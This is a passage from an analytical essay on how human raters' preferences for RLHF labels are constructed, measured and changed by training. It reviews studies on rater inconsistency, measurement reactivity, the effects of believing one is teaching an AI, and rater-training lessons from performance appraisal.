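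Raters may not have settled even whether they like or dislike something before they are asked. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. Some raters may therefore come to like or dislike the coin depending on how a trainer introduces it.

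### Whether practice uncovers a preference

The economist Charles Plott offered a rival account in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis is that people have stable preferences but don't fully know them at first. Beginners answer impulsively and somewhat at random. With practice, incentives and feedback on their choices, they find out what they want, and their choices become stable. Preference reversals would then be mistakes that people make while they are inexperienced.

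Plott knew the reversals were hard to eliminate. In 1979, he and David Grether had listed thirteen reasons why Lichtenstein and Slovic's results might not matter to economics, such as weak incentives and subjects who behave oddly around psychologists. They designed experiments to deal with these objections, but the reversals remained. According to Slovic, two later teams eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

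Those results fit Plott's hypothesis, but they would also occur if people had no preference to discover, because anyone who loses money by giving inconsistent answers has a reason to make them consistent. If practice uncovers existing preferences, similar people who start from different cues should converge as they gain experience. The groups in the noise experiment stayed apart, as we would expect if people build a preference around the first cue and then answer consistently with it.

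That is evidence against Plott for unfamiliar experiences priced in cents, but it may not hold for things people have dealt with for years. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position, which they attribute to most researchers, that people construct preferences mainly when they are new to something. A nurse probably has a settled preference between two explanations of wound care but may have none between two explanations of bond markets.

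Even if Plott is right, rater training seldom provides the feedback that his hypothesis requires. Unlike a shopper who has to drink the bad coffee they bought, a rater who picks the worse of two medical answers doesn't fall ill as a result, and learns only whether the trainer agreed. That kind of practice helps raters discover the trainer's preference. To help them discover their own, a developer would have to let them use the system, rely on its answers and see how things went before they labelled anything.

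### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for missing preferences in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's scores for how harmful various prompts are. They were looking partly for what the political scientist Philip Converse called non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

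Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical chatbot answers. In the rest, people scored different answers, some of which may have deserved different scores. In an appendix, 54.9% of pairs from a far larger PRISM pool are inconsistent, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 19.9%.

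The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who scored that prompt higher by a clear margin, as the researchers thought they should.

The three remaining pairs provide better evidence because a researcher judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. People scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Only one researcher judged whether prompts were equivalent, and a rater might see a difference that the researcher missed, but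 that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 100 points.

#### The 44 repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and whether it could reasonably be judged on several grounds.

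| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Error in the task | Real but unsettled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or circumstance | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **44** | **25 (57%)** | **14 (32%)** | **4 (9%)** | **1 (2%)** |

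One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone also gave 47 and then 1 to a chatbot reply that only repeated the prompt, which the researchers counted as an error in the task.

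The 57% is a share of contradictions, not of all labels. The researchers selected the cases because the scores diverged, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The link between greetings and non-attitudes also partly results from the method, since the researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't imagine a stable preference about it.

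The table is more reassuring about values than the headline figure suggests, because none of the non-attitudes concerned a moral or political question. But only four comparisons involved such questions, so the analysis provides very little evidence about the comparisons where developers most want to know what people value.

#### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency when they found that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random selection.

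A high ratio needn't mean that someone lacks a preference. One rater might give five prompts about animal cruelty scores of 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90 as the descriptions grow more graphic, while another gives all five a score of 85. The first rater's scores vary more, but that may be because they are paying closer attention. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the measure can't distinguish this kind of attention from inconsistency.

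The paper also doesn't explain how it gets 18.6% from its counts. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change after removing a random half of the raters, which would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

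A more reliable result is that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But if these raters do hold more permissive views, filtering for consistency removes their point of view from the dataset. Developers should therefore compare average ratings before and after filtering.

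#### Other explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several alternative readings, including that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that a missing preference and a preference that depends on context need different treatment, and that errors biased towards permissiveness won't average out. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that a developer can justify training on it.

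Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. The researchers respond that these persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This is a reasonable defence of the reactor example, but it is less convincing for the 18 greetings and thanks, which are about as unambiguous as items can be. Boredom would explain those scores just as well as a non-attitude would. The distinction hardly matters to a developer in those cases, because neither kind of label is evidence about values.

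A third objection is that the problem may be rare in practice or have little effect on finished models. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that both questions are open. But they show that some raters contradict themselves badly on identical or near-identical items, so a developer shouldn't assume that every label reflects a preference.

### Checks to run before the training starts

If a developer tests raters before they take a course, the course can't have caused any instability in their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, so that everyone answers 15 to 20 items twice. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest writing some items in two equivalent ways and letting people say that they can't judge.

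Twenty repeated comparisons are enough to catch severe problems but not subtle ones. Someone who guesses between two options will give the same answer twice about 10 times out of 20. Someone who favours one option 75% of the time will repeat their answer only 12 or 13 times out of 20, because the chance of matching is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. With so few items, luck can easily hide that difference. A developer can draw firmer conclusions by pooling repeated comparisons from many raters for each kind of question.

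Repetition also misses raters who have fixed on an arbitrary starting point. To check for this, a developer can randomly assign raters different but equally reasonable opening examples and see whether the groups still disagree after more experience. If they do, the examples helped form the raters' preferences.

Some raters are consistent because they have settled on an unintended meaning of the question. For example, some may take "helpful" to mean informative or comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, since no consistency check can reveal such misreadings.

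### What training can corrupt when the preference is new

If a rater has an articulated value, corruption has its ordinary meaning, because the label should reflect that value but reflects something else. If the rater forms a preference during the task, the formula for partial substitution has no earlier value *v* to use. Corruption can then be understood in three ways, which suit different comparisons.

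#### Nothing is lost

Training can't destroy a preference that raters never had, as when they compare things they don't care about, such as two polite greetings or two layouts of the same table. In these cases, a developer may as well teach a house style and record that the labels follow that style rather than anyone's preference.

Training can corrupt the evidence about raters' values even when they have no articulated preference beforehand, if they have basic values that bear on the question. Suppose a course teaches raters always to prefer the chatbot answer that gives a patient's relatives exact odds of survival. Some of the raters had never considered the question, so the course doesn't overwrite a preference they had articulated, but it does prevent them from weighing honesty against kindness for themselves. A developer who wanted their judgment on that trade-off has lost it.

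#### Some constructions are better than others

John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade take this view in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999). They compare measuring preferences to architecture, in which people build something, rather than archaeology, in which they dig up what was already there. Since builders can do good or bad work, they propose a "building code" for questions about value. Under this code, questioners should help people understand the problem, consider the alternatives and their own objectives, and face the trade-offs. They should also ask in more than one way to see whether the answers agree.

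Surveys about the environment had shown the need for this check. Economists ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland, for example, and use the answers in public decisions. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic list criticisms of these surveys, including that they leave out important information and that irrelevant context influences the answers.

By this standard, training corrupts a label if it makes the rater construct the preference badly. A course could improve the labels if it explains what a long medical conversation is meant to achieve, presents the considerations on each side and lets raters decide. But if it marks raters wrong for disagreeing with the staff, they learn to reproduce the staff's answers instead of constructing their own preferences. Training raters to judge by partial return is a doubtful case, because they must ignore where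 a conversation is heading, which is a poor way to form an overall judgment. It may be acceptable if they form that judgment first.

This answer suits complicated comparisons where people have relevant basic values and would benefit from help applying them. However, somebody must choose which considerations the course presents, and that choice can favour one side. Two sound procedures may also lead the same person to different answers, so a building code can rule out bad labels without identifying a single correct one.

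The right procedure also depends on the purpose. Payne, Bettman and Schkade distinguish helping people make a good decision from predicting what they will do. A developer who wants to predict which answer hurried users will click on should not ask raters to deliberate for an hour.

#### The consistent chooser may be an invention

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden go further in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), criticising economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. This method assumes that each person has an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences that psychological faults distort. The three authors argue that nobody has given a psychological reason to expect people's preferences to be consistent without these faults.

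They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, this customer may find the cake more appealing and want it more when it is at the front. Neither choice is then a mistake, and there is no hidden ranking of cake and fruit to find.

The reward function in RLHF plays the same role as that inner agent. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't identify a person's true reward function. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument raises the possibility that, for some comparisons, a person has no true reward function. If so, nobody can keep the promise to change how raters report their reward function without changing the function itself.

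Walasek and Brown (2023) similarly question whether people value everything on one universal scale. They point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits how a group can combine its members' rankings into one. If a person judges options by several standards with no common scale, the theorem also limits how consistent that person can be.

This answer fits comparisons between unlike goods, such as free expression and protection from abuse, when thoughtful raters keep changing their verdicts when the wording changes. It doesn't fit every comparison. Nearly everyone in the anchoring experiment valued the better wine above the worse one, and a rater who wants the van to do well will prefer missing a sheep to hitting it.

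When raters have no consistent preference, a developer can't define corruption as distance from their true preference, but can still examine how their answers depend on the question. If the same people choose the franker reply when asked about honesty and the gentler one when asked about kindness, both answers are evidence about what they value. Training them to give the same answer to both questions would raise their conformance to the preference model by removing that evidence.

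## Predicting how questions and training change raters' answers

Suppose a rater picks the direct route before a training course and the route with more coins after it. The rater may care about coins as much as before and only answer differently, which is a changed report. They may have come to like coins, which is a changed attitude. They may also keep choosing coins on later jobs where nobody asks them to. This is a changed behaviour, and it can happen through habit alone.

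A change in what raters report does little harm if the learner's preference model allows for it. A change in their attitudes means the value the developer wanted to measure is gone. A change in their behaviour spreads the effect of one course to other datasets, because raters often move between projects. No published study follows raters through a preference-model course and measures all three changes, so predictions must draw on research about surveys, economic games and workplace ratings.

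### How much a question changes the person who answers it

Psychologists use the term measurement reactivity for changes in people that result from measuring them. *Reactivity of Measurement in Health Psychology* (French and Sutton, 2010) reviews evidence that questionnaires and other measurements can affect what people think, feel and do. For example, a survey about exercise might remind someone that they meant to exercise more, and so partly cause any increase that researchers later record.

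The best-studied case is the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour changes how often they do it. Researchers usually express its size as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread between individuals. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give different sizes:

- Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *The Question-Behavior Effect*, pooled randomised trials on health behaviours and found a difference of 0.09.
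- Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, covered a wider range of behaviours and found 0.24.

If half of the people who weren't asked would go for a health check, a difference of 0.09 means that about 54% of those who were asked would go, and 0.24 means about 60%. Even these figures may be too high, because Rodrigues and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish studies that found an effect and the others go unpublished.

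So merely asking raters to compare segments will probably change their later behaviour very little. This is an inference, because the trials measured outcomes such as health checks, not labels. It doesn't extend to courses that tell people which answers are correct, because the trial participants only answered questions.

Survey researchers study a related problem called panel conditioning, in which people who answer the same survey repeatedly begin to answer differently from newcomers. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, discuss changes in respondents themselves and in how they report. For example, someone interviewed every year about politics may start to follow the news and form opinions. Respondents may also change only what they report, as when they notice that saying "yes" to owning a car leads to ten more questions and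 say "no" the next time, even though they still own the car.

If choosing "can't judge" opens a text box for an explanation, experienced raters will probably choose it less often. Their labels would look more decisive with practice, and a developer might conclude that practice had clarified their preferences when the raters had only learned to avoid writing explanations.

### People who think they are teaching a machine

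Raters usually know that their labels will train a system, and this knowledge may affect their answers even before they take any training course. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this idea in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

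The researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to the Washington University in St. Louis news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. All participants responded to offers. Some learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, while others heard nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from a fairer AI.

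#### The design in detail

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. Each participant responded to 24 offers of a share of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. In every round, participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their choice.

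In the first experiment, participants in the training group expected to meet the AI in a later session, so they might have rejected low offers to get better ones from it later. The second experiment therefore added a group who knew that the AI they trained would meet only other people.

| Experiment and group | People (trained / control) | Unfair offers accepted, compared with control | Standardised difference |
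|---|---|---|---|
| First: will meet the AI | 110 / 103 | Fewer (p = 0.01) | 0.36 |
| Second: will meet the AI | 127 / 101 | Fewer (p < 0.001) | 0.62 |
| Second: only others will meet the AI | 107 / 101 | Fewer (p < 0.001) | 0.69 |

The last column gives approximate values converted from the paper's test statistics. The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly, so self-interest doesn't explain the change. Both groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair, apparently because they turned down more $4 offers. There was no such difference in the first experiment.

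These effects are several times larger than the question-behaviour effect, although the comparison is loose because they concern choices made on the spot. The stakes were low, because participants received only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost them at most 15 cents and, on average, less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might stop teaching fairness if it cost them more. But raters usually lose no money by choosing one segment over another, so low stakes make the experiment more like rating work.

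The webcam is a weakness in the design because only the training groups saw it, and people may behave more strictly when reminded of being watched. These two experiments can't separate that effect from the wish to teach. The researchers also didn't tell participants how the AI would use their choices. Treiman and colleagues expect people to reject even more low offers if told that the AI is trying to maximise its own earnings. If so, raters' guesses about how the learner works could also affect their labels.

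#### Why a different choice need not mean different values

Teaching can change a responder's choice without changing their values. Suppose, using invented figures, a responder would get $2 from an offer and minds its unfairness as much as losing $1.50. Normally they accept, because they come out 50 cents ahead. Now suppose they think rejecting the offer will make a future AI fairer, and this is worth $1 to them. They reject, because $1 is more than the 50 cents they would gain by accepting.

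A learner that ignores the teaching motive will infer that avoiding the unfairness is worth at least $2 to this person. That inference is wrong, even though the person sincerely wanted a fair AI and acted accordingly. Similarly, a rater who slightly prefers short chatbot answers might pick the shorter one every time to make sure the system learns this preference, and a Bradley-Terry model would treat this consistency as evidence of a strong preference.

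Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the ultimatum-game work as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgments to teach a system norms. This goes a little beyond the experiments, because the participants were playing for money, not annotating, and those who rejected low offers may have been following their own judgment about how an AI should behave.

#### Whether the change lasted

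If teaching were the only motive, the responder in the example would go back to accepting $2 once the teaching stopped. Treiman and colleagues tested this by inviting participants in the 2024 study to play again and telling them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI earlier kept up their changed behaviour.

The researchers conclude that turning down unfair offers had become a habit. This is plausible, but a changed attitude would produce the same result. Someone who has spent a session rejecting such offers may have come to mind unfairness more, or may now think of themselves as a person who doesn't put up with it. The second session shows that later behaviour changed, but not whether habit or a changed attitude caused it.

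Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, offered a more modest explanation in the WashU release. The experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without their thinking about future consequences. If so, the training groups gave more weight to a value they already had, rather than misreporting their values or acquiring new ones, and there is no special reason to treat the control group's choices as the true ones. The same caution applies when untrained raters serve as the baseline for trained ones.

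#### Training an AI to respond

In the original experiments, the same choices could both teach the AI fairness and increase participants' later earnings. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated the two by having people train an AI responder. In three experiments, some participants learned that the AI would later respond to proposals that they or other participants made. Those who expected to make the proposals themselves had a selfish reason to accept unfair offers during training. They would earn more immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them in the follow-up.

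Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on intuition rather than deliberation when they train AI. The rejections are good evidence that participants weren't simply calculating profit, but a person could also think carefully and decide that a fair AI is worth the money. Either explanation matters for planning rater training, because raters may bring a view of how the system should behave that planners would not predict from the instructions or the raters' own interests.

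### What raters believe about the agent

Raters can also change their answers because they have learned something about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues' preference model accounts for this. Ordinary regret assumes the agent will act perfectly after each action, while their belief-based model assumes it will act as well as the rater expects.

Suppose, using invented numbers for their cliff road, that two raters care equally about time and crashes. Both value arriving by the cliff road at 10, going over the edge at −50, and taking the longer road, which is always safe, at 6. The first rater expects perfect driving, so she values the cliff road 4 points above the longer one and picks it 98% of the time. The second expects the car to go over once in ten trips, so he values the cliff road at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is 2 points below the longer road, and picks it only 12% of the time.

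#### The driving study

To see whether real people respond this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed participants videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey traffic laws and successfully overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video at this stage. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time with a risky manoeuvre and the other drove more cautiously.

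People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, a delta of 0.31 would mean that a random person who saw the crashes was more cautious than a random person who saw the good driving about 66% of the time.

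Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so the study shows that two opposite introductions can make raters answer differently from each other, but not that either one measurably changes their answers on its own. The analysis also excluded 113 of the 259 participants for failing attention and quality checks. To reduce noise, the researchers then kept only answers given with extreme confidence, and the effect on less confident answers could be larger or smaller.

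Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car. As evidence, they had GPT-4 score what participants wrote about the car's driving after the video, and those who had seen the crashes rated it lower. But they didn't measure how much participants cared about safety. Watching a car hit obstacles could change people's attitudes by making accidents feel more important, as well as making accidents seem more likely. When asked whether they would ride in a self-driving car, the group that had seen the crashes accounted for the largest share of refusals, which would fit either explanation.

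#### Which belief a trainer should teach

Raters who are told nothing about the agent will make their own guesses about it, so telling them nothing may not be the safest choice. Dandekar and colleagues tested the consequences using simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random on a small grid with a goal and a cliff. The table shows the trained agent's average score (higher is better).

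| Random moves the agent makes | Rater expects no random moves | Rater expects half to be random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.47 |
| Half | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the better result in both rows, but not in every setting. An agent that moved at random a tenth of the time did better with labels from raters who expected no random moves (3.11) than with labels from raters who expected the correct amount (1.47).

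Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or periodically showing them its latest behaviour while they label. This training can improve labels without teaching raters what to value. But a trainer who picks an unusually alarming clip would push the labels towards caution, and the learned model could then overstate how much caution raters want. The developer should show all raters the same material and record what it was.

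### What employers learned from training raters

The closest precedent for training raters is performance appraisal, in which supervisors score employees. Supervisors tend to give everyone high marks, which is called leniency, and to let a good impression of one quality raise the marks for the others, which is called halo. Employers responded with courses in which instructors described these errors and told supervisors to avoid them.

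Bernardin and Pence tested such a course in *Effects of Rater Training* (1980). The trained raters showed less leniency and halo than untrained ones, as intended, but rated less accurately. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the course had taught a new response set, a habit of answering in a particular pattern regardless of what the person being rated had done.

Training raters to avoid high, uniform marks can make their marks less accurate. Suppose an employee deserves 6 out of 7 for each of punctuality, clarity and teamwork. An untrained supervisor who likes the employee gives 7, 7 and 7, and is off by 1 point each time. A supervisor who has learned in training that high, uniform marks look suspicious gives 6, 4 and 3. These marks seem to distinguish better between the employee's strengths and weaknesses, but they are off by an average of about 1.7 points.

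The mistake was to judge ratings by their pattern. Judging them by conformance has the same weakness, because conformance is also a pattern in the answers. A course that warned raters against choosing "no preference" too often, or against always favouring longer answers, could create a response set in the same way. Raters would start to avoid those choices even when they were right.

#### Teaching a shared standard

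Later courses taught supervisors what good work looks like. In frame-of-reference training, trainers define each quality, give examples of poor, average and excellent performance, and have supervisors practise rating sample employees. After each rating, the trainers explain which score was correct and why. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, found that the training raised accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. An updated analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), *Rater Training Revisited*, found a smaller but still substantial gain of 0.50.

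These studies give weaker support than they seem to for training raters with worked examples and marked practice, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. They measure accuracy as agreement with scores that experts assigned to the same performances. The course teaches the experts' standard, and the test measures how closely supervisors apply it. If a supervisor sincerely valued kindness to customers above speed, but gave up that priority after the course because the experts ranked speed higher, the test would count the supervisor as more accurate.

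Agreement with experts is usually the right test for an employer, and for raters who are supposed to extend a developer's judgment. But if the labels are meant to show what raters themselves care about, no expert has the correct answer. The appraisal results show that people can learn a standard from examples and feedback. They don't show whether people still hold their own standards afterward.

### Which features change a report and which change an attitude

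Some features of a session give raters a new way to answer without giving them a reason to think differently. The clearest example is a question that names a quantity to calculate, since people in the delivery game followed partial return even though they doubted it.

Another version of the ultimatum game provides evidence that lessons can change attitudes. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, participants first responded to offers for themselves, then learned another person's preferences, and finally responded for themselves again. The offers ranged from 90% for the proposer to 90% for the participant. Each supposedly came from a different, randomly chosen stranger, so participants had no particular proposer to reward or punish. The paper concludes that people can learn an aversion to inequality in this way, including inequality in their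 own favour.

In the last phase, nobody asked participants to answer as the other person would, so they probably weren't just following an instruction, though they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The resemblance to rater training is worrying, because a rater who spends an hour learning which answers the staff prefer and then gives their own opinion goes through much the same sequence.

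The table applies this evidence to features that a trainer controls. Entries marked as inference have no direct test with raters behind them.

| Feature of the session | Most likely change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The question names a quantity to work out | Report | Delivery-game results and survey, though assigned values limit what they show |
| Trainers describe how able the agent is | Report, through a changed belief | Driving study, which did not measure values |
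| Raters hear that their labels will train a system | Report, and possibly a lasting habit | Ultimatum-game studies |
| Pay or continued work depends on agreeing with staff | Report | Inference from raters' incentives |
| Practice pairs leave out the disputed values | Report | Inference |
| Raters practise predicting someone else's preferences | Attitude | Inference from the inequality study |
| Trainers give moral or practical reasons for preferring an outcome | Attitude, if raters find the reasons convincing | Inference |
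| Marked practice covers questions on which raters have no settled view | Attitude | Inference from work on constructed preferences |

The same feature can affect people differently. If a committed campaigner stays in the job, graded practice on how a chatbot should discuss abortion will probably change the answers they report but not their opinion. Someone who has never thought about the question may adopt the trainers' answer and later defend it as their own. The two could give identical labels, but the second person would be less likely to notice that anything had changed.

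Pay and instructions stop influencing raters when the job ends, so a report that depends on them should revert when raters answer privately for a different employer. An attitude should carry over. A habit may also carry over, as it seems to have done in the ultimatum game, where people kept rejecting unfair offers after they no longer had a reason to teach. A habit should weaken when raters slow down and explain their choices, but this is also an inference, and the ultimatum-game results give some reason for caution about it.

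## Choosing between changing the raters and changing the learner's model

When labels don't fit the assumed preference model, a developer can train the raters to fit it or give the learner a different model. The better remedy depends on why the labels don't fit. A developer can work through the question in this order:

1. Collect some labels from untrained raters and pick out the comparisons on which they most often contradict the preference model.
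2. Ask raters to explain those answers, and work out the cause.
3. Correct mistakes about facts, wording and arithmetic without telling raters which segment is better.
4. If the contradictions persist, explain the rule and ask whether raters accept it.
5. If they don't accept it, leave the raters alone and change the learner's model or the comparisons.

### Four causes of a mismatch

Take segments A and B from the coin example. Both last 3 moves, but A collects 2 coins and ends 6 moves from the destination, while B collects none and ends 2 moves from it. A has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −3. If the learner assumes partial return and a rater picks B, there are four likely reasons:

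- The rater misunderstands the task, for example by thinking that the van pays for each coin it takes.
- The rater misreads the question and takes "better" to mean "nearer the destination".
- The rater miscalculates. They mean to add up the points but overlook both coins, see a tie at −3 and guess.
- The rater disagrees. They know that A scored more and still think B is better, because it leaves the van in a better position or because they dislike coins.

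The label is the same in each case, but the developer can usually tell the cases apart by asking the rater what happens when the van takes a coin, what they think the question means, and what each segment scored. A rater who answers all three correctly and still picks B is disagreeing, not misunderstanding.

Training is easy to justify for the first three causes because it helps raters do what they were already trying to do. Someone who overlooked two coins would want to know, and the developer, who wrote the question, is entitled to explain what it means. Correcting these mistakes should bring the labels closer to the rater's values. But a rater who disagrees is already reporting those values accurately, so training that changes their answer makes the label less accurate evidence of what they value. The exception is a rater whose job is to extend the developer's judgment.

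Trainers can easily mistake a rater's disagreement for misunderstanding. "The van loses 1 point per move" is a fact about the game, but "long answers waste the user's time" is partly a value judgment, even if a trainer presents it as a fact about chatbots. Trainers can test a correction by trying to state it without implying which outcome is better.

Arithmetic lessons carry the same risk, because a trainer who marks the sums using a coin value of +1 also teaches raters that value. The practice program could instead ask each rater for their own point values and use those to mark their sums.

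#### Mistakes about the agent

A rater's false belief about the agent's abilities is also a misunderstanding, but the people training the raters may not know what the agent can do either. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage such a belief can do.

If a rater misjudges the long-run worth of one action by δ, the finished agent's expected total falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step carries relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.9, misjudging an action by 1 point can cost at most 10 points. The proof assumes one-step segments, labels without noise and a mistake about only one action.

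Dandekar and colleagues measure the mistake against the belief that would lead to the best finished agent. They accept that finding this belief may require knowledge nobody has, because it depends on how the agent turns out. This is another reason to follow their advice and show raters the agent's latest behaviour rather than teach them a confident forecast.

### Asking raters whether they accept the rule

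Researchers who study decisions have long faced a similar problem. When people break a rule of rational choice, they may have made a mistake or they may reject the rule. One way to find out is to explain the rule and see whether they want to change their answers.

The best-known case is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered balls:

| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
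|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| S | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose P over Q but S over R. This violates the independence axiom, defended by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a result two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. P and Q pay the same on balls 12–100, and so do R and S. If we cover that column, the two choices are identical, so anyone who picks P should also pick R.

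Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave students problems of this kind and written arguments for and against the axiom. Most of the students who had violated the axiom continued to violate it after reading the argument for it. They seem to have disagreed with it rather than misunderstood it. Drilling them in the axiom might have made their answers consistent, even though they had considered it and rejected it.

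Subjects in later experiments were more willing to revise their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which of several rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. The subjects then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had accepted. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit them.

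Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They broke the standard axioms into steps small enough to seem self-evident, showed students where their answers conflicted and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. The exception involved regret, meaning the ordinary wish that one had chosen differently.

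These results are compatible. Slovic and Tversky's students read a good argument for breaking the rule, which may have made it easier for them to stand by their answers. People also have reason to accept some rules and reject others, so a developer can't assume that raters will accept partial return because students accepted an axiom about investments.

#### Whether people are only yielding

The main objection to these experiments is that people may change their answers to please the experimenter. Telling someone that two of their answers conflict suggests that they did something wrong, and changing one is an easy fix. The objection is stronger for the retirement study, where the money was imaginary and subjects lost none by changing their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design is less open to it, because subjects chose the rules themselves and could resolve a conflict by giving up the rule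 instead of changing the choice. Slovic and Tversky's students also show that people don't always change their answers under this kind of pressure.

A developer could adapt the method for raters as follows:

- Explain the rule together with the best argument against it. For partial return, this is that the rule can favour a van that drives away from its destination.
- Ask raters privately whether they accept it, and pay them the same either way.
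- When a label breaks a rule that the rater accepted, let them change the label, withdraw their acceptance or leave both as they are.
- Teach a second, randomly chosen group the opposite rule with equally good arguments.

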